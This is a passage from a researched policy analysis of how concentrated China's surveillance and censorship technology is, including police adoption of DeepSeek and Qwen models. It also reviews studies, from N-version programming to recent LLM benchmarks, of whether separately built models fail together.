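The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites and the tools people use to reach them, is much more centralised. In September 2025 a large collection of internal files leaked from Geedge Networks, which *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes as a provider of the firewall's commercial version. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) analyses more than 7,000 of the leaked files and identifies dozens of companies that contribute parts, including the security firms Venustech and Topsec and the secure-chip maker A Hamson.

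The system has several suppliers, but DomainTools places one product at its core, the Traffic Secure Gateway, which inspects internet traffic and applies the blocking rules. National hubs send rules to provincial and city nodes, and administrators in Beijing or the provincial centres can apparently send new software to equipment across the country. The nodes therefore share an update channel even when different companies made their hardware. Regional staff can adapt some rules to local priorities, so not every instruction goes to every node.

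DomainTools may exaggerate how central the gateway is. The files belonged to Geedge, the company that makes it, and any company's files will contain more about its own products than about anyone else's. The analysis also spells out the name of one logging tool three different ways, so its finer details may be unreliable. But one would expect a system that has to block the same sites nationwide to have national hubs that distribute rules.

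The companies that run social media and other online services build or buy their own censorship software, so it won't appear in police tenders. Smaller services can rent moderation from a cloud company. IDC credits Tencent's cloud business with a very high share of the market for controlling risky content but doesn't give a number. Two services that rent from Tencent could share a model while keeping different lists of banned terms. Large platforms can afford their own models, so online censorship is probably split between a few big in-house systems and one or two suppliers shared by many smaller services.

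### Language models

Language models are the most important layer for the argument because a model could connect surveillance, policing, censorship and administration. Sales figures are also least useful for this layer. IDC found that Volcano Engine handled nearly half of all language-model use through public clouds in 2025, but government buyers mostly prefer to install models on their own servers. IDC names Baidu, SenseTime and China Telecom's AI company among the leaders in that market, which it finds less concentrated. It attributes the lower concentration to government customers buying region by region and sector by sector.

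DeepSeek isn't on IDC's list of leading suppliers to government, even though its models are popular with government agencies. The model weights are free to download, so another company can install them in a police station without DeepSeek selling anything. IDC would then count the sale for that company.

Cheung and Lau published the most detailed study of DeepSeek's official customers through the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, in October 2025. They found dozens of tenders over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These tenders came from the army's procurement portal, though, and were a tiny fraction even there, because the portal posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the resulting contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a computing equipment maker from Shanxi province.

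Cheung and Lau had no comparable count of police contracts and relied mainly on articles in Chinese police and security journals. Most police uses other than drafting documents were pilots, in which DeepSeek combined information from different cases, wrote incident reports and advised officers on the street. Cheung and Lau also describe police using it to analyse faces and crowds on video. That is harder to believe, because DeepSeek's best-known models at the time, V3 and R1, handled only text. The journal article behind the claim may also have been describing what police could do with DeepSeek rather than what they were doing.

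A 2025 paper by Qiwen Lin, who works at China's main police university, gives a similar impression. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* reports clear benefits for analysing incidents and planning patrols, but it also finds that barriers to sharing data were getting in the way, and it recommends pilot projects. That recommendation suggests that police nationwide did not yet depend on DeepSeek.

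Most of the newer procurement evidence is again about the army. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees found that the army had sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. It had also explored models from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, on isolated networks. If the police are like the army, they are experimenting with several model families at once, although DeepSeek and Qwen appear most often in the evidence.

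### How a supplier count can mislead

Suppose twenty district police bureaus each hire a different local company to build an AI assistant. Judging by the contracts, the market would look perfectly fragmented. Now suppose that fourteen of the companies build on DeepSeek, four on Qwen and two on Baidu's Ernie. Of the 190 possible pairs of districts, 98, or slightly over half, share a model family. A blind spot in DeepSeek could affect fourteen districts that appear unrelated.

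Having many integrators makes it more likely that their systems share a base model. Training a large model is far too expensive for a small company in one province, so it will usually take somebody else's and add local data and a new name. The Chinese army buys from a wide range of companies. Of the 338 organisations in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of AI-related military contracts, close to three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. Far fewer companies develop strong Chinese base models than supply the army.

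People can identify rebranded hardware by examining it. The Intercept (2021) reported on a video recorder that a reseller had supplied to the US Army under the brand name Amcrest. IPVM compared it with a recorder from Dahua and found the same ports in the same places and nearly identical software. A fine-tuned language model on a police server is harder to recognise, even for its buyers. The two House committees want a standard that would let American buyers identify the model inside a product, which suggests that they often can't do so either.

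A supplier count can also make a market look more concentrated than it is. If China Telecom won all twenty contracts, it could still install different models in different districts, depending on what each district had asked for. Hikvision's cameras range from mid-2010s ones that can do little more than match faces to new ones that officers can search with a written description. A flaw in the new software won't be in the old cameras. Market shares count only one year's sales, whereas failures depend on everything still in use.

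Spending is also a poor guide to importance. A login system used by every officer in a province might cost less than a few hundred cameras, so its supplier would have a tiny market share. But a fault in that system could lock out the whole force.

The tender record is also incomplete. According to Introvigne, C4ADS acknowledges that agencies may not publish their most sensitive contracts. The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), based on more than 100,000 bidding documents, found that agencies scatter these documents across hard-to-search pages and often take them down quickly. National security bodies have more to hide than a county buying cameras, so the public record probably overrepresents small local purchases and makes the apparatus look more fragmented than it is.

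Even a complete set of tenders would leave out a lot about models, because buyers often specify what a product must do but not how. A notice from Liaoning province in ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* required equipment that could identify more than a hundred car brands with 97% certainty by day and 93% at night. A supplier could meet that requirement with its own model or someone else's. The C4ADS records for Xinjiang also stop in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, so they reveal almost nothing about language models.

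China isn't unusually secretive about this. The study of six systems that Bernard summarises found that information was scarcest on design, development and testing. Even so, its researchers were able to learn more about the technology behind Xinjiang's policing platform than about Flock, an American network of number-plate cameras.

### Which layers are concentrated

Network filtering is the most concentrated layer, because its regional nodes take their rules from the same hubs. Cameras come next. Hikvision probably has between two-fifths and half of the Chinese market, and counties that buy separately still get its standard software, but the mix of old and new equipment limits how far one flaw can spread. Recognition and speech software are fairly fragmented, and installation is extremely fragmented. Moderation on private platforms probably falls in between.

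Many companies sell language models to China's police and censors, but their products probably rely on a much smaller number of base models. The evidence for this concentration is indirect, drawn from the economics of training, DeepSeek's free weights and army tenders, because nobody outside the Chinese government seems to have counted which models its police forces run.

The first premise is therefore already true of the firewall and partly true of cameras. For the apparatus as a whole, it is a forecast. Whether it comes true depends mainly on whether the police come to rely on the language models they are piloting and, if so, how many base models they use.

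## Why governments settle on a few domestic models

The number of base models China's police use depends partly on who chooses them. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts. If every county picked its own model, police could end up using many different ones. But the central government wants higher levels of government to choose, a shortage of advanced chips limits how many companies can train a good model, and official lists exclude most foreign products.

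### The October 2025 guidelines

Under the guidelines from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission, each province sets up one platform to manage the computing, models and datasets that its offices use. The province can run models centrally and offer them to lower levels over the government's administrative network. Cities follow the province's requirements. Counties should in principle use the models and computing of the government above them, and should not build their own.

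The guidelines justify this partly by cost and partly by security. They warn of risks from "fragmentation" and of "model silos", meaning systems that one department builds and others can't use. The security argument is reasonable, since a provincial team guarding one platform will probably do better than a hundred county offices with hardly any technical staff. As with the thirty offices that moved to one shared system, there would be fewer failures, but each would affect more offices.

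The guidelines centralise by province, not nationally, which limits how far they push the country towards a monoculture. If five base models are good enough for government work and every county picks one at random, two counties have the same model 20% of the time. If every province instead picks one at random for all its counties, and the provinces are equal in size, the figure rises only to about 23%. But a blind spot in one model then affects all of a province's counties or none of them, rather than about a fifth of the counties in each province, so a county can't get a second opinion from a neighbour in the same province. The counties would also share the provincial platform's hosting, whichever model it runs.

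The guidelines are also fairly loose. They offer departments a "basic reference", and the phrase "in principle" allows exceptions. One platform can host several models. The guidelines suggest cross-checking between models for public services, but the models can come from the same family, so a province could comply by checking one version of Alibaba's Qwen against another. They also ask for emergency plans, but these needn't include a spare model.

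Local governments seem to be following the policy. *政府数智化转型发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), a report on digital government by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院, describes them as continuing to stress centralised AI capacity.

### The police have their own network

It is less clear that the guidelines apply to the police. They list support for law enforcement among the suggested uses, but in Chinese official language "law enforcement" also covers the work of market inspectors and other civilian officials. The provincial platforms run on what the guidelines call the e-government external network. Secrets must stay out of unclassified models, and classified systems must follow the secrecy authorities' own rules.

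Another passage directs "vertically managed departments" to coordinate their models and computing. Local branches of these departments report to a higher office of the same department. Chinese police forces answer to both the local government and higher-level police, so it is unclear whether the passage applies to them.

In the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's tender for population-management software, most of the system sits on the separate police network and sends its queries to the bureau's own large-model platform. Branches that add knowledge bases must follow a bureau-wide technical guide. Shanghai's police have therefore copied the arrangement in the guidelines within their own force. The separation isn't complete, because the parts that deal with the public use servers from the city's big-data centre. One rich city is weak evidence for the rest of the country, but if other forces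 do the same, a province's police and civilian offices would have separate hosting and could still run the same weights.

The tender also shows why a police force would want to share a server. It is for an assistant that answers officers' questions about household registration and identity cards. At peak times the assistant must handle about 100 requests a minute, with an average response time of up to ten seconds, so at most about 17 requests would be in progress at once, in a city of some 25 million people. A powerful server bought only for this assistant would be idle most of the time.

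A single national police model would be a bigger step. The guidelines call for the central departments in charge of each field to explore jointly training specialised models for it. If the Ministry of Public Security did this and every force adopted the result, policing would be a nationwide monoculture even if each province chose a different model for its civilian offices. There is no public sign that the ministry has done this.

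### DeepSeek's head start

Many governments had picked a model before the guidelines existed. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later Shenzhen had installed the full version on its government cloud, and within another week it had opened the service to every city agency, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. Guiyang, a provincial capital, was using it for its complaints hotline and to dispatch emergency services.

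"Fully deployed" is probably an overstatement, because seven weeks is enough time to install and announce a model but not to reorganise an office around it. China Brief also found no evidence at that point that the state was using DeepSeek for surveillance, although police forces were announcing their own trials around the same time.

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attributes the speed of adoption partly to political incentives, since provincial leaders wanted to attract investment and look competent. An official who installs the same model as everyone else also has an excuse if it goes wrong. Such imitation could produce a monoculture without any order from Beijing.

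### Scarce chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working for months. The Carnegie Endowment considers it economically unviable for each province to train one from scratch, so provinces have to choose from what a few companies offer. American export controls keep the number of companies small because, since 2022, they have restricted China's access to the best chips and the machines for making them.

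Huawei makes the main Chinese substitute, the Ascend line of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and that together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a chip supplied with data. Demand in China is so strong that Huawei has put its overseas rollout on hold, as Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

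Good AI chips are so scarce in China that a large share of them can end up in one place. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet Horinger is one of the biggest sites in China, and by August it had taken about 11% of all the 910C chips, Huawei's previous generation.

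China appears to have enough chips for every county government to run its own model, so the chip shortage doesn't force them to share one. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so six chips can hold a copy, and a server with eight leaves some memory for processing requests. One such server for each of China's 2,800 counties would take 22,400 chips, or 1.5% of Huawei's estimated production for 2026. China also has unused data-centre capacity. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, notes that data centres in three subsidised inland regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity. The shortage mostly limits who can train models, along with heavy uses such as having a large model watch video around the clock.

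Counties also share because it's cheaper. If each of a hundred counties needs a server 10% of the time, independently of the others, twenty shared servers are enough about 99.9% of the time, so the province can buy twenty instead of a hundred. But the saving depends on the counties being busy at different times. In a wave of protests, when the regime needs the model most, many counties would want it at once. If half of them did, twenty servers could meet only 40% of the demand.

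A shortage of computing power is also pushing different models onto the same hardware. DeepSeek can't buy all the computing it needs, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported in December that V4.1 Flash, one of DeepSeek's newer models, was already handling substantial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

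If Huawei succeeds, three offices using DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie would run models with different weights on the same chips and the same Huawei software. A bug in that software could stop all three, though it wouldn't give them the same blind spots. DeepSeek's code also runs on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, so its dependence on Huawei comes more from politics and supply than from engineering, and could ease if Washington loosened its export controls. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

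### Approved products and registered models

Chinese government buyers are also under pressure to choose domestic technology. In December 2023 the state began publishing lists of processors, operating systems and databases that its evaluators consider secure, and every product on the first lists came from a Chinese company. Shanghai's police tenders reflect this policy. The population-management system runs on domestic servers, and another Shanghai Public Security Bureau tender requires a case-handling system for nearly 50,000 users to work with Chinese processors, operating systems and databases. The case-handling system includes a legal language model meant to summarise cases, find contradictions between statements, draft documents and suggest penalties.

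These rules narrow the choice of hardware more than the choice of model. A police force that must use Chinese processors can still pick from all the leading Chinese models. But if the approved equipment has a fault, the force can't switch to an American supplier.

A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration. Under the 2025 guidelines, government departments may use only filed products for general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, but they may train their own models for specialised work such as law enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Beijing alone had 216 by February 2026, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

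Registration therefore keeps out services such as ChatGPT while leaving officials hundreds of Chinese products. Many of these, like the products of police suppliers, may share a base model. The register may also make the models more alike, because developers who want approval all have to train for much the same test. The Carnegie Endowment describes audits that focus on whether a model responds appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

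### What pulls the other way

Chinese developers compete fiercely, and most of them give their weights away. By Epoch AI's count, which Luong uses, the number of open Chinese models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all have strong ones. An office unhappy with its model can download another. The guidelines also encourage competition between suppliers and payment by use, which make it easier to switch.

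But free weights also let rivals build on one another's models. Luong found more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. One of the most popular models there in late 2025 was a video-captioning tool that ByteDance had fine-tuned from a Qwen model, which is made by its direct competitor Alibaba.

DeepSeek did something similar when it trained smaller models to imitate R1. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, started from Qwen's weights. With 32 billion weights, it fits on a single 910C, so it would appeal to a police station with little hardware. The officers would say they use DeepSeek, so if another station used Qwen, the two stations might think they had diversified even though both models came from the same parent.

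Provincial favouritism probably affects who installs and hosts a model more than which model is chosen, so it adds less variety than one might expect. Provinces have competed for years to become AI centres, and officials like to buy from local companies. Anhui could choose iFlytek, which has its headquarters there. But most provinces have no leading developer to favour, and those that do haven't always favoured it. Shenzhen, home to Tencent and Huawei, put DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, on its government cloud. Beijing, where Baidu is based, used DeepSeek for an assistant that helps businesses with their paperwork.

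Ministries' reluctance to share data is a stronger obstacle to centralisation. The researcher at China's main police university who studied DeepSeek found that barriers to data sharing were holding it back, and the guidelines' repeated calls for shared datasets suggest that many departments still don't share theirs. Keeping data separate stops one ministry's false records from misleading another, but it does little to prevent shared blind spots, because ministries that exchange no data can still download the same model weights.

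China will therefore most likely have many separate hosts, divided by province and ministry, running a few model families. DeepSeek and Qwen are the most likely to be among them. This system would be fairly well protected against a nationwide power cut or network fault, but much less protected against a flaw in a widely used base model.

### Smaller countries

Few other authoritarian states have this much choice. Russia's main developers of large language models are Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the technology company Yandex. If the Russian government insisted on models from these two, it could give its agencies one main system and one alternative. Other Russian companies build on foreign weights. T-Bank's T-pro models, for example, are adapted from Qwen.

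The United Arab Emirates has far more money and better access to American chips. It also has its own model family, Falcon, developed by a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. But when a university in Abu Dhabi and the local company G42 released the reasoning model K2 Think in 2025, they too had built it on Qwen. A model's national brand may therefore be a poor guide to where its weights came from.

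Iran is in a weaker position because sanctions cut it off from American cloud services and from legal purchases of advanced chips. The obvious workaround is to download open weights, and Qwen is an easy candidate because, according to Luong, it handles 119 languages. Nobody abroad could switch off a copy running on an Iranian server, but Iran would inherit errors that its own engineers didn't introduce and may struggle to find, particularly in Persian, which makes up a much smaller part of the training data than Chinese or English.

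## Do separately built models fail separately?

Suppose a province runs DeepSeek in its police stations and Qwen on its complaints hotline, each on its own servers. The two models might still misread the same posts, in which case having both would do little to reduce blind spots. Research dating back to the 1980s shows that separately built systems fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, though less often than identical copies do.

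### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The early research was about N-version programming, in which several teams build the same program separately and the system uses the answer most versions give. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s Swedish State Railways was running two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. If both programs make the same mistake, they agree, so this check doesn't catch it.

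*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

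Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and some students checked for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer because computers round numbers. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so one university's teaching didn't cause them. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several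 of the same mistakes.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. But the experiment was limited to a single problem, and its longest program had only about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that voting is useless.

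### Why strangers make the same mistakes

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that separately built programs might fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if no developer copied from another.

For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong. If you pick two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and by the definition of variance this equals

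*p*² + σ²,

where *p* is the average of θ, which is also the failure rate of a typical program, and σ² is the variance of θ. Independent failures would give *p*² alone. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if σ² is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and half of all programs fail on them. On the other 99%, only 0.5% of programs fail. A typical program then fails on about 1% of inputs:

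*p* = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995.

If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about one input in 10,000. The actual chance is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025,

or one in 400, which is about 25 times as high. Nearly all the joint failures are on the hard inputs.

Voting helps much less in this example than it would if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs fails on 0.51% of inputs, instead of 0.03%. Adding more programs barely lowers the failure rate. Half of all programs fail on the hard inputs, so the vote on those inputs is wrong half the time however many programs take part, and the overall failure rate can't go below 0.5%. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, voting would make the results on those inputs worse, and a large enough panel would get them wrong almost every time. Eckhardt and Lee found cases in which a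 voting system is less reliable than a single program, and others in which adding versions helps up to a point and then hurts.

This is a problem for a regime, because the cases it cares about most are likely to be hard ones. Most posts a censorship model checks are about ordinary subjects like lunch or football, and any decent model classifies them correctly. A new slang phrase for a gathering, or a protest by a group that has never protested before, is much more likely to cause errors in several models at once. So two models can seem nearly independent in everyday use and still fail together in a crisis.

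A ministry could test whether its models fail separately, but this gets harder as the models improve. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. If two models each miss one case in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same case about once in 100 million cases, and checking this would take several hundred million cases with known answers. Police software is far less reliable than flight controls, so a ministry could quite easily measure how often its models fail together on routine cases, but it has no test cases for a kind of protest that hasn't happened yet.

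### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of language models, covering more than 350 of them. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered some 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

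Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same basic design. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs. One plausible reason is that a good model gets most easy questions right, so its remaining errors are mostly on questions where a wrong answer looks right, and other good models tend to choose that answer too. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors but will share a larger proportion of them.

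Kim and colleagues also found that one of Google's models and one sold by a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. No public statement connects the two models, but they may well have a common origin that a buyer of both could not have seen. The same could happen with the rebranded models that Chinese integrators sell to police.

The 60% figure measures how similar two models' wrong answers are, not how often both are wrong. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a post, has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The similarity matters more when a model has to describe what a post is about. If one model takes the slang phrase in the shopkeeper Lin's post to mean a sale and another takes it to mean a football match, both are wrong, but their disagreement might prompt an officer to read the post.

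That kind of useful disagreement seems uncommon. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

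Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter of its list. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, but around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were a poor fit, so part of the agreement was probably correct. But the result suggests that 20 police units, each free to choose its own model, could still all put the same people at the bottom of their lists.

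### Hard questions or shared training?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) casts doubt on how to interpret that study, which Nikhil Garg also worked on. It reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method borrowed from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty removed much of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models. Two models that pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will agree a lot even if they have nothing else in common. The adjustment removes roughly the effect that the variance term represents in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

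The difficulty of a question isn't known in advance, though, so the method estimates it from the models' own answers. Thirty copies of one model would all get a given question right or all get it wrong. The method would therefore classify every question as either trivially easy or impossibly hard, and the thirty copies as independent.

Jo and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they looked at OpenAI's models alone. The models appeared uncorrelated because "hard" meant "hard for OpenAI's models". When the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement. On the larger leaderboard, whose models are more varied, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths. So at least some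 of the overlap there comes from shared origins.

A joint failure harms a regime whatever its cause. If all four offices miss Friday's gathering, a crowd forms outside the district office whether the slang was inherently obscure or the models had all learned from the same web pages. Knight and Leveson likewise set the cause aside and based their test on how often their programs failed together. The cause matters more for fixing the problem, because a model from another developer may get a case right if the error came from a shared origin, but not if the case is too hard for any model on the market.

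Another way to separate the two explanations is to measure difficulty without using the models at all. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used sentence pairs that 100 people had already labelled, so that disagreement among the people could serve as the measure of difficulty. Nine models from seven developers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth is

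*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the correlation. This is the same bracket that raised the variance for thirty offices, except that here it reduces the number of useful opinions. For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, it gives about 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model, a version of Qwen, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

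How hard people found the questions explained only about 7% of that shortfall. With a finer measure of difficulty, and on other sets of questions, it explained up to about a third. This doesn't contradict Jo and colleagues, because some cases could be hard for every current language model but easy for people. Panels of human readers were worth about four to six independent votes, roughly double the figure for the models. That comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of the 100 people had chosen, so an error that most people made would have counted as correct. Still, it suggests that an officer who reads the original posts could be a more independent check on a model than another model.

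### AI agents repeat the missile experiment

Researchers have also returned to N-version programming itself, now that AI can write many versions of a program cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They had 23 models, including several versions of Qwen, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs.

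Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About 68% of all possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Voting made it almost harmless, because the other two programs in a trio usually outvoted it. The failures that remained after voting came mostly from one mistake that many models made. They confused the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them, which produced wrong results on the same 419 inputs.

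Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If these are the eighteen with the circle mistake, 31% of random trios include at least two of them, and 31% of 419 is 131, the same as the average number of failures under voting. That would mean voting removed nearly all failures except those caused by the shared mistake. The programming language made little difference, since the same 419 inputs caused joint failures in all three languages.

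A broader study was less encouraging. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A typical program that had passed a few basic tests solved its problem completely 88% of the time. A vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%. The three-program vote achieved only 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and 27% when all three came from the same model.

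The programs failed on much the same tests whether the researchers asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or something unconventional. If this also applies to reading police reports, branches that give one base model different instructions will gain very little diversity. Using different models did help, but their failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This fits the theory that failures coincide where the inputs are hard.

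Nogueira and colleagues also found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. This and the finding that more accurate models overlap more can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two models failed the same test, while the other study counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. A strong model could fail tests that other models pass and still choose the same tempting option as other models when it gets a multiple-choice question wrong.

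### The overlap depends on the task

Authoritarian governments also want AI to predict unrest, so forecasting errors matter. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions about world events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

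The 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two independent forecasters who always say 50% would have a correlation of 1 on this measure, because the outcome shifts both errors by the same amount. Unless the human figures were calculated the same way, the comparison with people is also unreliable. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias. Models with this bias might all predict protests that never happen, and an interior ministry could take their agreement as confirmation.

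The models were also old by the time the study appeared. Results for the same brands vary a great deal between studies. In Spiro's study, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74. In Kohli's, they had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measured how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, and an average correlation of 0.90 among eight other models. The versions differed from study to study, so not all of this variation comes from the tasks. But it would be unwise to measure two models' independence on one job and assume it applies to another.

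Family names aren't a reliable guide either. Kohli's pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models estimate unfamiliar quantities, found no clear difference between pairs within a family and pairs from different families. Two answers from different models were less correlated (0.59) than two from the same model (0.91), but thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 are still worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

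Switching to a different model seems to reduce shared errors more than retraining from the same base. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained a small Qwen model twice to judge the quality of other models' answers, changing only the random numbers used in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A ministry that wanted a second opinion would therefore do better to buy another developer's model than to retrain its own.

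### Chinese models

China's police will mostly choose among Chinese models, but most of these experiments compared one or two Chinese models with American ones. The results give no reason to think that Chinese models fail separately from foreign ones. In Kohli's panel, the errors of DeepSeek-V3 and a French model, Mistral Large 3, had a correlation of 0.56, one of the three highest. Removing DeepSeek slightly increased the panel's effective number of independent votes.

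DeepSeek and Qwen models can differ on political material that a censor would care about. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a question about extremism on which two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, both chose the wrong option and an older Qwen model chose the right one. On a question about a disputed reef, V3 was wrong, R1 replied cautiously without choosing an option, and Qwen was right again. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate DeepSeek's weaknesses, so the cases don't show how often the two families differ.

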